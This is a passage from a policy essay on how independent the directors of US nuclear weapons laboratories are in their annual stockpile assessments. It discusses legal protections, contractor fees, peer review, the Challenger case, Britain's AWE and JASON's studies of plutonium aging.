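Congress enacted the original ban on retaliation on November 18, three weeks after the hearing, so Hecker and Tarter wrote their answers without its protection. Their expertise probably helped protect them, since an administration that wanted the treaty ratified would have found it hard to dismiss the people whose confidence it was citing. Hecker also stepped down as director that year, which may have made it easier for him to be frank.

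### The 1999 treaty debate

All three directors testified before the Senate on October 7, 1999, when the new protection was nearly two years old. The Senate Committee on Armed Services (1999) listed them on the same panel as Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, with a closed session to follow. In testimony published by International Information Programs (1999), Richardson argued for ratifying the treaty and warned that rejecting it would deprive Americans of their best means of stopping nuclear tests.

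John Browne, who had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos, was more guarded. In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (Browne, 1999), he said he was confident that a fully supported program could maintain the deterrent without tests. But several trends were reducing his confidence each year, including budget shortfalls and a growing number of problems in the stockpile. He also admitted that the laboratories had no definitive answer to what "tripwire" should lead them to recommend a test.

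Browne had sounded more certain in February 1998, when he and the other two directors briefed Clinton at Los Alamos. A collection of statements on the treaty from the government's International Information Programs quotes them as "confident" that stewardship would maintain the deterrent without testing. Supporters of the treaty could quote that statement. Browne did not contradict it in 1999, but he added conditions that it lacks and a list of worries that opponents could quote.

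Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most outspoken of the three. A subsidiary of Lockheed Martin then ran his laboratory, as he noted in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (Robinson, 1999). Hecker recalled in his interview that Robinson had essentially called the treaty a bad idea, and that Browne and Tarter had failed to distance themselves from him. People then remembered the hearing as the time all three directors declined to support the treaty. A news report by the US Information Agency (USIA, 1999) instead described them as cautiously optimistic about stewardship but concerned about retiring scientists. Both summaries obscured how much the directors differed.

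The next day, the Energy Department issued *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors*, in which Robinson, Browne and Tarter (1999) said they had consistently held that the stockpile "remains safe and reliable today". The department had an obvious interest in publishing the statement, but it is compatible with what Browne had told the senators, which was that he was confident in the current stockpile and worried about the future. On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, according to International Information Programs.

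Robinson openly opposed his own department's policy and still remained director of Sandia until 2005. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the law protected him, because most senators agreed with him about the treaty and an administration that had just lost the vote would have gained little by punishing him. A director who opposed both the White House and the majority in Congress would have less political support.

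Hecker thought that directors should not take sides on such treaties. He reasoned that a president can hear arguments about arms control from countless people, but only three can tell him that the laboratories have lost confidence in the weapons. A director known for campaigning for or against testing would be less believable on that point. Hecker kept to technical matters, but he said that some people accused him of selling out because he had not fought the ban. Section 6126 offers little help against that kind of pressure, which came from politicians and colleagues who wanted a different answer than the President did.

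### Disagreement in the 2005 cycle

GAO found that in the 2005 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about the adequacy of their scientific tools, and the directors and Strategic Command disagreed about the long-term need for tests. These disagreements are better evidence of independence than the treaty hearings, because the directors were writing classified reports and had no audience to please. Officials who wanted to present a united front would probably have resolved the disagreement about testing first, yet they left it in the summary for the President. But a disagreement about the long term requires no immediate decision. Officials might have pushed harder for agreement if one director had insisted on a test the following year.

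### After the 2025 call to resume testing

When President Trump called for nuclear tests in October 2025, Laura McGill had already signed Sandia's letter for the year, so whatever she wrote about the need for a test was not a response to him. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had until December 1 to submit theirs, so either could have written knowing that he wanted tests.

Even then, a director did not have to contradict Trump, because he had not based his call for tests on a defect in an American weapon. A few days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also said publicly that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. That gave the directors less reason to correct the President in public, where section 6126 would not have protected them anyway.

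None of the three directors is widely known to have endorsed or opposed the President's call for testing. McGill said publicly that she was confident in the stockpile, which suggests she saw no urgent technical need for a test, but she may still have thought one would be useful. The first letters written entirely after the call are those for 2026, which are classified.

The directors also publicly supported reforms at the Energy Department in 2025 and 2026. Such support is weak evidence about their assessments. A director may back a reform because it would help the laboratory, because the Secretary asked, or to keep a good relationship in case there is bad news to deliver later, and the public statement could be the same in each case. The statement shows what a director was willing to say with the Secretary listening. Officials may reasonably treat it as a sign of cooperation, but it doesn't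 indicate how much margin a warhead has.

A director's public support for a policy does not imply that the director has softened the classified letter. In 1997, in a single answer to Kyl, Hecker praised the stewardship program and reported declining confidence in the stockpile. Someone with a clearance could look for signs of pressure by comparing a director's letter with the technical reports and red team findings from the same year. For example, a director might praise a reform that cut staff and then stop listing staff shortages as an obstacle to the assessment. If the technical reports still described the shortages as a problem, the praise would start to look like a sign of pressure.

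## Independence from the employer and the laboratory's own interests

The company that employs a director earns a fee for running the laboratory and hopes to keep the contract, so it may prefer a director who sounds confident in the annual letter. The laboratory also needs money for staff and machines, which gives the director a reason to sound worried. Section 6126 forbids anyone, including company executives, to punish a director for an opinion, but a director can still overstate confidence or worry without being asked to.

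### Hiring, pay and dismissal

The operating company chooses the director, subject to NNSA's approval. The Los Alamos contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, requires the person in charge of the site to be "satisfactory to the Contracting Officer", the official who administers the contract for the government. It also lists "key personnel", and the two sides change the list by amending the contract. In one such amendment, the Department of Energy (2025) revised a list headed by Thom Mason, the director. At Sandia, the Department of Energy (2020) replaced the whole list under its standard key personnel clause, so the company there probably needs similar consent.

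NNSA can also have a director removed. If the company keeps an employee whom the Energy Department considers incompetent, careless or insubordinate, the contracting officer may order the company to remove that person from the work, with the approval of the NNSA administrator or the Secretary of Energy. This power extends to the "most senior key person" for "serious contract performance deficiencies". But NNSA added that it does not intend the clause to affect the scientific integrity of people who must give the President or Congress independent technical judgments about the stockpile. The addition cites an old section of Title 42, where the ban on retaliation evidently used to appear. The clause is a "class deviation", a change to a standard clause that applies to more than one contract, so the Livermore and Sandia contracts probably contain it too.

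The addition would make it awkward for officials to dismiss a director openly over a letter. It would help less if they gave another reason, and a laboratory with thousands of employees nearly always has a late project or safety lapse that they could call a serious deficiency.

The company can also dismiss a director, though NNSA makes early dismissal expensive. If Triad removes a key person in the first three years of the appointment without the contracting officer's written approval, it forfeits three years of the salary, bonuses and relocation costs that the government reimburses for the position. NNSA presumably wanted to stop bidders from winning with an impressive team and then moving it elsewhere. The rule also gives a new director some protection, but a company that earns more than $40 million a year could afford the penalty. Mason has led the laboratory since Triad took over in 2018,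 so the rule no longer protects him.

Every year, Triad must submit the director's pay, including any merit raise, to the contracting officer with a justification that covers the director's performance. The officer decides how much the government will reimburse, and Triad could add its own money. The government does not pay for severance if the director loses the job. The company and the agency therefore both have leverage over the director. If they disagree about a letter, either may protect the director from the other, but if both dislike it, the director has to rely on section 6126 and on supporters in Congress.

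### What the fee rewards

NNSA's statement of work for Los Alamos lists the "Laboratory Director's annual assessment of the stockpile" among the tasks of the contractor, Triad, together with simulations, flight tests and reliability reports. The assessment is both the director's personal duty under the statute and part of the work the government pays Triad to do. Under the *FY 2022 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2021), NNSA judges Triad's performance against set criteria to decide how much of an "award fee" the company has earned, so a late or careless assessment could cost Triad money.

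In the contract year that began in November 2023, Triad could earn a fixed fee of $21.84 million and an award fee of up to $27.85 million, for a maximum of $49.69 million. It earned $47.19 million, about $2.5 million less than the maximum. Assuming NNSA paid the fixed fee in full, Triad received 91 percent of the award fee. It had received 66 percent in its first year and between 87 and 89 percent in each of the next four.

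NNSA can reasonably mark a laboratory down for delivering its technical reports late, leaving out a weapon type or failing to explain the sources of its uncertainties, because none of these faults depends on whether a warhead's margin is large or small. But if the fee rose whenever a director reported undiminished confidence, the director's letter would be weak evidence. The fee clause in the Los Alamos contract does not mention the director's conclusion.

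Quality is partly a matter of opinion, though, and an official who dislikes a gloomy report may sincerely think it is a poor one. NNSA also makes Triad responsible for "better partnering, particularly regarding stakeholder discussions and messaging". Officials could read this as a request for ordinary courtesy, such as warning the agency before a difficult hearing, but they could also use it against a company whose director told Congress something the agency wanted to play down.

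A laboratory's fee can also indirectly reward a favorable answer, even when nobody has asked for one. Suppose NNSA grades a laboratory on certifying a refurbished warhead by a certain date. A director with doubts about the primary could spend another year on experiments and lose part of the fee, or sign on time and keep it. The yearly assessment is less exposed to this problem because a director can report serious doubts and still meet the deadline.

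The timing gives some reason to suspect that the director's letter could affect Triad's award fee. The letter is due on December 1, and NNSA must tell Triad its fee by December 15. The NNSA administrator sits on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which receives the letter, so the agency can know what the director wrote before it settles the fee, which one official sets unilaterally. There is no public evidence that anyone has cut a fee because of a letter, but NNSA could reduce the worry by adding to the fee clause the same assurance about independent judgments that it put in the removal clause.

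### Keeping the contract

A company has much more to lose than one year's award fee. NNSA's *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition (JOFOC)* explains the agency's plan to extend the Livermore contract without inviting other bids. HigherGov, which compiles federal contracting data, shows the contract's potential end date moving from 2027 to 2031 and its potential value rising from $56 billion to $93 billion. Most of that money pays for the laboratory's work, but the extension also gives the company four more years of fees. NNSA took Triad's performance into account when it extended the company's Los Alamos contract by five years, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security’s Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022).

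The director has a personal stake in the contract that most of the scientists lack. When Triad took over Los Alamos, NNSA required it to offer existing employees their jobs first, except for the positions of key personnel and the managers who reported directly to them. The director and the director's closest colleagues therefore could not count on working for the next company, as a weapons designer could.

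Past losses suggest that a director who wanted to protect the contract should worry mainly about accidents. Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA ended the previous Los Alamos contract after a series of safety and management mishaps. In 2014 a drum of waste from the laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and NNSA withheld about 90 percent of that year's fee. Under Triad's contract, the most serious breaches of safety or secrecy normally cost at least 26 percent of the fee and can cost all of it.

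Overstating confidence in a warhead is also a risky way to protect a contract. Inspectors open another set of weapons every year, and the company would look far worse if they found a fault the director had played down. The risk of exposure is lowest for the nuclear explosive package, where there might never be a test that could reveal an overconfident judgment.

### Reasons to find problems

A laboratory that reports a problem may get money to study it, which gives directors a motive to exaggerate doubts. This motive was unusually strong in 2006, when Los Alamos and Livermore were competing to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be easier to maintain and certify without nuclear tests. GAO noted in its study of the annual assessment that NNSA also wanted to build a plutonium center to make parts for the new warhead. The directors who hoped to win this work were also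 assessing the old warheads, and poor assessments would have strengthened the case for replacing them.

The most important finding about aging in 2006 went against the laboratories' strong interest in short lifetimes for plutonium pits. That November NNSA announced, based on studies by the two laboratories, that the pits in most US warheads would last at least 85 years, much longer than earlier estimates. Opponents of the new warhead quickly used the finding against it. This is only one case, and the JASON scientists reviewed the studies, which would have made them harder to slant.

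The operating company gains less from a bigger budget than one might expect, because NNSA set Triad's yearly fees for running the laboratory when it awarded the contract and does not renegotiate them each year. Large construction projects are an exception, since the agency can agree on a separate price or fee for each. The stronger temptation to seek a bigger budget probably comes from inside the laboratory. Scientists want better instruments and interesting work, and a director may sincerely believe that what is good for the laboratory is good for the country.

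NNSA tried to limit this kind of lobbying by warning, as GAO recorded, that technical reports should not become "advocacy platforms". An engineer may write, for example, that measurements of plutonium under pressure are too imprecise to show which of two models is right, but should not recommend a particular machine as the remedy. A reader can then accept the finding and look for a cheaper remedy.

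The warning did not cover the director's own letter, which goes to the President, so the letter could still contain the advocacy that NNSA kept out of the technical reports. This is probably unavoidable because Congress asks directors whether their tools are adequate.

A laboratory's motives to sound confident and to sound worried probably don't cancel out, because they affect different questions. A laboratory does best by reporting that its weapons are sound today and will stay sound if funding continues. John Browne told the Senate roughly that in 1999, and an honest director could easily believe it. A reader can't tell from the tone of such a report whether it is honest or self-serving. Conclusions that go against the laboratory's interests, such as the long pit lifetimes, are better evidence of candor.

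### The move to company operators

The University of California, a public institution, ran Los Alamos and Livermore by itself for decades. After a series of security and safety failures at Los Alamos, the government put both contracts up for competition. Consortia of the university, Bechtel and other companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. They could earn several times the fees the university had received.

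Critics of the change can argue that a large fee alters what managers focus on. Officials have to justify the payment, so they set measurable milestones. Managers then concentrate on the milestones, and scientists conclude that their employer cares more about the score than about the weapon. A university has another reason to value candor, because its reputation depends on its research. It also risks less by annoying the government than an engineering company that is bidding for other federal work.

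Defenders reply that running a plutonium facility is an industrial job, and that the university's record led to the competition. They can also point to Sandia, which a subsidiary of AT&T ran without a fee for more than forty years before Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, took over in 1993. Paul Robinson's bluntness in the 1999 treaty debate shows that a director with a profit-making employer is not always cautious. If the government employed the directors, they would work directly for the officials whose policies they might have to contradict.

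A National Academies committee examined the change in a report first released in 2012 and found that trust between NNSA and the laboratories had broken down badly enough to threaten the quality of the laboratories' science. Many laboratory employees blamed the new companies, but the committee attributed much of the trouble to the government's detailed supervision. Officials had responded to earlier failures with more rules and inspections, which scientists took as a sign of distrust.

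In 2014 a panel created by Congress reached a similar conclusion. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led Strategic Command. The panel found that NNSA's semi-independent position within the Energy Department had not worked and that the agency's relationship with its contractors had deteriorated. It recommended replacing award fees with fixed fees and basing contract extensions mainly on mission performance. Augustine was hardly a neutral judge of contractors, since his old company still ran Sandia at the time. But the recommendation is more persuasive because it would have removed a source of extra income for companies like his.

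The government did not fully adopt this advice. In the year beginning November 2023, the award fee still made up 56 percent of what Triad could earn. Another panel followed NNSA's reforms for four and a half years and reported progress on problems it called long-standing. Its final report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), discusses how to enable the laboratories to be "objective, honest brokers". The Energy Department paid for the study, and several panel members had retired from the three laboratories, so they knew the subject well but were not complete outsiders.

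Distrust can distort an assessment even when everyone is honest. A scientist who expects officials to overreact may keep quiet about an odd result until it is confirmed. Officials who think the laboratories exaggerate may dismiss a genuine warning as a request for money. A fixed fee would ease the suspicion that directors write their assessments to get a good grade, but it would not give officials the expertise to recognize which warnings are serious.

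### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-documented case of a contractor changing its technical advice under pressure from a customer. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA. On the evening of January 27, 1986, its engineers learned that unusually cold weather was forecast for the next morning's launch. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and let hot gas escape. In a conference call, the company advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

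NASA managers challenged the advice, and one said he was appalled by it. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

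The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued instead that NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and gradually come to regard the damage as acceptable, so the managers thought they were following normal practice. Both explanations could be partly right. Vaughan's is more troubling for the weapons laboratories, because changing the contractor's fee would not prevent the problem she described. A director who had reported the same small anomaly every year for a decade might stop seeing it as a warning, whoever the employer was.

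A laboratory director is in some ways better placed than Lund was. An assessment takes about 14 months, so nobody has to settle a disputed physical question in one evening. The officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, whereas the President and Congress receive a director's letter unchanged. But this protects only what the director has signed. Thiokol's engineers lost the argument inside their own company before the signed recommendation went out, and a laboratory director could likewise overrule the designers before signing. Mason at Los Alamos and Budil at Livermore also combine technical and managerial duties, as Lund did, since each runs the operating company as well as the laboratory.

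Thiokol's engineers also found they were expected to prove the launch unsafe, though they had assumed someone would have to prove it safe. They had too little data on cold O-rings to prove either. A weapons scientist who thinks a nuclear test is necessary faces a similar difficulty, although the director can at least list the test as one that "might have value".

### Britain's return to state ownership

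Britain has tried removing the private operator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Private contractors ran it from 1993, and by 2020 the operator was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the arrangement, and on July 1, 2021 it became AWE's sole owner. The staff remained employees of the AWE company and did not become civil servants.

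The ministry said it wanted a simpler relationship with AWE and more flexibility in managing the deterrent. It had reason to be dissatisfied with AWE's construction work, because the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, had reported earlier in 2020 that a new warhead assembly facility would cost more than twice the original estimate and open about six years late. The ministry did not argue that private ownership had made AWE's scientists less candid, so the British decision is better evidence about how to manage large projects than about how to get honest assessments.

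State ownership removes the shareholders' interest in a fee and the need to win the next contract. But it also means that the ministry that orders the warheads owns the organization that judges them. If the United States did the same, a director who doubted a warhead would no longer have to consider Honeywell or Bechtel, but the government would be the director's only employer, and the director's independence would depend more on section 6126. The motive to find problems would also remain. AWE is developing a replacement for Britain's current warhead, and its scientists have as much reason to want that program to continue as they would under a private operator.

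## Independent challenge by other experts

Neither a different employer nor a legal right to speak freely helps when a director is honest but mistaken. The laboratories rely on other experts to catch mistakes before the directors sign. Four kinds of team do this as part of the annual assessment:

| Team | Members | What they work with | Who receives their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Experts from all three laboratories | The technical reports and interviews with staff | The director under review |
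| Dual validation team | Weapons experts from the other design laboratory | All inspection and nuclear test data, plus their own calculations and experiments | The laboratory responsible for the warhead |
| Independent assessment team | Weapons experts from the other design laboratory | Their own computer models of the weapon | The director who asked for the review |
| Strategic Command's advisory team | Mostly retired laboratory and military experts | Briefings from the laboratories, NNSA and the armed forces | The commander |

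Congress authorized "dual validation" teams in the defense act for fiscal year 2010, and officials later renamed them Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams.

### Red teams

Every director must use a red team. GAO found in 2007 that red team members could interview laboratory employees without telling management first. Some members had retired, so they had no career there to protect. But the teams had no separate budget and could not run experiments or collect data. They could only question the people responsible for a technical report and make recommendations to the director.

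A red team is therefore better at finding a weak argument than at replacing it with a stronger one. Its members might ask why analysts let an input vary by 5 percent when 10 percent seems just as plausible. If the analysts defended their choice and the red team still doubted it, the director would have to decide between them without new evidence.

Los Alamos shared its red team's findings only with the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff. Red team members may write more bluntly for a small audience, but designers can't respond to or learn from findings they don't see. The President and Congress receive only the director's summary of the findings, so a red team with a serious objection depends on the director it is criticizing to report that objection fairly.

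### The rival laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore can examine each other's work more deeply because each can independently model a nuclear explosive package. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes an early attempt at this kind of review. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately studied the W76 warhead, one from Livermore and Sandia's California site and the other from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in New Mexico. Each team reviewed the warhead's design, test history and inspection records to judge whether it still met its military requirements. The laboratories then replaced this "dual revalidation" with smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

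Transferring the W80 to Livermore had a similar effect. Livermore's staff had to work through a Los Alamos design before they could refurbish it, and Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times.

In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and NNSA created a regular procedure, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. A director specifies issues concerning the safety, reliability or effectiveness of each weapon he or she is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory builds its own model of the weapon, checks that the model reproduces past test results, and simulates the weapon's performance against its requirements. The team reports directly to that director, whose own designers respond. The director considers both views when writing the annual letter.

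When Congress authorized dual validation teams, it gave them resources that red teams lack. The law gives them access to the inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and requires them to make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. In PolicyRisk's copy of *Title 10, Armed Forces*, the government's stockpile plan must also provide for "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. But Congress let the NNSA administrator decide whether to set up dual validation teams at all.

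A second model is valuable because a simulation can match an old test for the wrong reason, and a team with different codes is less likely to make the same mistake. The two laboratories long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature, and they had developed their versions in fundamentally different ways. They studied where each version fit the data and where it didn't, which resolved some of the disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations.

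The audience for a review also affects how people give and take criticism. In the competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each laboratory criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by NNSA and Defense Department officials. The criticism improved both designs, but the National Academies committee found that it also left deep resentment, because the scientists had no chance to answer one another's objections privately first. Current and former directors told the committee that the independent assessments worked well partly because nobody won or lost. The findings went to the director, and no funding depended on them.

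A weakness of the private arrangement is that the director chooses the questions. A director who has never thought of a possible fault will not ask the other laboratory about it, and one who fears the answer might leave the question out.

### Strategic Command's advisers

The commander's advisers, formally the Strategic Advisory Group Stockpile Assessment Team, offer some protection against this because they set their own agenda. Before their annual conference, they send the laboratories a list of topics. For 2006, according to GAO, they asked Los Alamos and Livermore about progress on QMU and on a study of how long plutonium lasts. They also asked NNSA how it would deal with shortfalls in its support for the stockpile, such as delayed inspections.

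These advisers serve the commander, who signs a separate report to the President. If a laboratory director dismissed their concern about a warhead, the commander could still include it in that report. Members of the team also briefed a working committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

The National Academies committee knew of no other standing technical review of a whole weapon. It noted that the team had identified subjects for further research and weapons that needed closer inspection, but that its work lacked the technical depth of true peer review. Committee members who had been associated with the team praised it highly, which counts for less than praise from outsiders. The advisers do not depend on the director or the contractor, but many trained at the laboratories and still rely on them for briefings. They could easily share an assumption that everyone in the profession makes.

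### The 2015 study of peer review

For its 2015 study, the National Academies committee visited all three laboratories, heard presentations from their staff and asked how many reviews of nuclear weapons and weapons science each laboratory took part in. Each reported about 800 a year, or more than three every working day. The figure is rough because the laboratories counted differently. For example, only two included work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics.

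About half of the reviews used only the laboratory's own staff. The other 400 or so at Los Alamos and Livermore were split about evenly between reviews that included people from elsewhere in the weapons complex and reviews that included people from outside it. These numbers show that review is routine, but they don't measure how often reviewers find problems.

In one of the committee's examples, a review at Sandia found a way to reuse parts in a refurbished B61 bomb that saved over $1 billion. In another, reviewers found that a part was deteriorating, but their evidence was too weak to persuade the production team to pay for a full fix. The Air Force and Navy also sometimes declined changes that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost. The laboratories supplied most of these examples and had a reason to pick flattering ones, although they mentioned some failures.

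The committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was mostly "healthy and robust". It found that managers visibly valued peer review and that scientists had good reasons to take part, including the wish to avoid an embarrassing mistake. Its main procedural complaint was that, for most reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold one, whom to invite or what to do with the findings.

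A more serious concern was that the two design laboratories might become too alike. Staff and managers were moving between them, and the Energy Department was encouraging them to share codes and methods of analysis. Sharing saves money and spreads good ideas, but some observers feared it would compromise the laboratories' independence. The committee advised directors to watch who sat on review panels and recommended that the laboratories keep separate design capabilities and different methods.

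Sharing code can weaken a second laboratory's check more than people expect. Suppose each laboratory's codes have a 20 percent chance of hiding a certain kind of error. If the codes are independent, the chance that both hide it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If both laboratories use the same code, the chance stays at 20 percent. If there is an even chance that the error lies in a part they share, the chance is 12 percent, three times the chance with independent codes. In all three cases, the director would hear that two laboratories had checked the weapon and agreed.

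The committee also warned that the number of scientists with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons was falling and would reach zero "in the next decade or so". By that estimate, few are left now. Their successors have learned about nuclear explosions mainly from codes and old records, so it matters even more that scientists at the two laboratories learn from different codes.

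### Sandia's missing counterpart

Sandia cannot ask a rival to redo its analysis because no other American organization has the same depth and breadth of expertise in the nonnuclear parts of weapons. The teams that studied the W76 in the 1990s had the same difficulty. Sandia provided a separate group of systems designers for each team, but most of the component specialists came from New Mexico.

Sandia has several partial substitutes. An internal Independent Surety Assessment team, which experts join for up to three years, reports to the director. It is separate from the groups whose work it checks, but in 2014 it had no members from outside Sandia. An advisory board includes people from the armed forces and the other two laboratories. Sandia can also test far more of its work than the design laboratories can, so it depends less on a second opinion.

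Sandia described to the National Academies committee a mathematical error its staff had made involving a safety signal in the system that arms, fuzes and fires a weapon. Such a signal is meant to be a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce. Testing and in-house reviews missed the error. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

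Testing would probably have been a poor way to find this error. A few hundred trials can't confirm that a signal will occur by accident less than once in a million times, so engineers have to rely on the mathematics. The reviewer needed to understand the mathematics but not the whole weapon.

The British reviewer was therefore not a peer in the way that Livermore and Los Alamos designers are peers of each other. A designer from the rival laboratory can rebuild a model of the primary, which a mathematician or university physicist could not do. But people who have worked on weapons for years may stop noticing an assumption that looks odd to a newcomer. The laboratories need both kinds of reviewer, and Sandia has more reason than the others to look for newcomers because it cannot have a full rival.

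The committee found that Sandia's reviews of components and subsystems only occasionally used outside technical experts, although its new written guidance called for broad outside participation. It recommended that Sandia bring in more outside experts and, for its most important problems, have independent teams of its own staff produce competing designs. Internal competition would be a reasonable second best to outside review, but the teams would still share a director, a budget and many habits.

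### JASON and the aging of plutonium

Plutonium aging is a good test of outside review because the laboratories, NNSA and their critics all have a stake in how quickly it happens. If pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, wear out soon, the country needs factories to replace them. Since 2004 the JASON scientists have repeatedly examined what the laboratories know about plutonium aging.

In their first full assessment, the laboratories reanalyzed past nuclear tests of pits of different ages, measured the properties of old plutonium, and simulated how a primary would perform as those properties changed. They also aged some samples artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays quickly and so causes decades' worth of radiation damage in much less time.

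In *Pit Lifetime*, JASON (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) judged the laboratories' approach scientifically valid and found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". For the rest, the laboratories had proposed or begun remedies. JASON saw no sign that the alloy used for pits was swelling from voids created by radiation, which happens in some reactor materials and had been an early worry. JASON was less satisfied with the data on plutonium's strength, because the laboratories had measured it under conditions much gentler than those of an implosion.

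They also explained why a pit's lifetime depends on more than plutonium. A pit's life ends when the weapon's margin, M, shrinks to the size of its uncertainty, U. If margin starts at M₀ and falls by a known amount S each year while uncertainty stays at U₀, the lifetime is (M₀ − U₀)/S. If scientists are unsure of S, U also grows with time, and the calculated lifetime depends on how they combine the errors.

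Take the invented warhead used earlier, with a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 15 under one model of the primary or 25 under another. Suppose aging removes 0.1 unit of margin a year and, in the last two columns, that this rate could be off by 0.1:

| Starting uncertainty | Lifetime if the rate is known exactly | Lifetime if the two uncertainties are simply added | Lifetime if they are combined as independent errors |
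|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 150 years | 75 years | 113 years |
| 25 units | 50 years | 25 years | 46 years |

The whole table uses the same expected rate of plutonium aging, but for the warhead with little spare margin, the choice of method nearly doubles the estimated lifetime. JASON therefore gave highest priority to having other experts check the laboratories' estimates for the less certain weapons within weeks. That check was largely finished before the report came out. JASON saw the main problem in these cases as the margins and uncertainties a weapon has when it is new.

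NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) gave the laboratories' figure of at least 85 years alongside JASON's figure of 100. NNSA did not explain the difference, but JASON, which was reviewing the laboratories' work, was more optimistic than they were.

In 2009 JASON studied the refurbishment of warheads, with access to classified design information. Lewis's *JASON LEP Study* (2009) reports that JASON found no evidence that aging and refurbishment had increased the risk to the certification of deployed warheads. Lewis thought this should end plans to replace them with new designs. Arms Control Today's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* reports Representative Michael Turner's objection that the study did not make him confident that the stockpile could be sustained for the long term under a test ban. JASON had partly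 supported his objection by warning that the expertise every option relied on was under threat.

JASON's next study of plutonium, in 2019, was much shorter because Congress had asked for more than the group could finish in a summer. JASON instead wrote a brief letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to the Senate. It saw no impending problem, but complained that the laboratories had not given studies of aging enough priority over the previous decade, and worried that their codes might not be valid for older pits. It also urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because recreating the facilities and skills would take so long that the stockpile would eventually include some 80-year-old pits.

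In its covering letter, NNSA agreed with JASON's findings. It said it was still uncertain how older pits would perform, and that it would reuse some pits and replace others. It planned to have the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year during 2030. In 2021 it also began a ten-year research program on pit aging.

### The withheld summary

In an appropriations act for fiscal year 2024, Congress asked JASON for a full study of plutonium aging. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a summary dated March 25, reported that scientists had begun to see some effects of aging after 2010. But it found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on how the weapons perform now. JASON expected the laboratories to have updated estimates for each weapon by fiscal year 2030 if the research received enough support.

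JASON also warned that some statistical analyses, especially of historical data collected for other purposes, were difficult and risky. It wanted "rigorous external peer review" before anyone used them for important decisions. It probably had old nuclear tests in mind, and in 2007 it thought that the laboratories had already learned all they could about aging from those tests. A director who receives a new analysis of the same tests should probably ask what has changed.

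NNSA nearly kept all of this from the public. In July 2026 it released a copy of JASON's summary with both pages of text blanked out, although the cover was marked unclassified. It cited a freedom of information exemption that mainly protects internal government deliberations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* raised the question of whether the agency was suppressing science that conflicted with its program.

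Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA released the full summary on August 7 but withheld the underlying report. Clements (2026), of the watchdog group Savannah River Site Watch, attributed the release to information requests and a threatened lawsuit. He complained that the public comment period on the environmental effects of pit production had closed on July 16, three weeks before the public could read JASON's findings.

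Critics of the new factories thought the summary proved them right. Jay Coghlan, the head of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said in a news release that the aging argument "doesn't really hold water", as Fretwell reported in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026). Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in the group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the new pits are really meant for new warheads. NNSA interpreted the summary differently, according to Fretwell, and had defended its production plans at public hearings that May.

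JASON recommended that NNSA establish the ability to make pits, because that ability "may be needed to provide options" if aging later causes problems. So Coghlan goes further than JASON when he argues that the factories are unnecessary. But JASON dropped the urgency of its 2019 letter and did not support a particular number of pits. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, acknowledge the recommendation and mainly dispute the program's speed and scale, which is a stronger position than Coghlan's.

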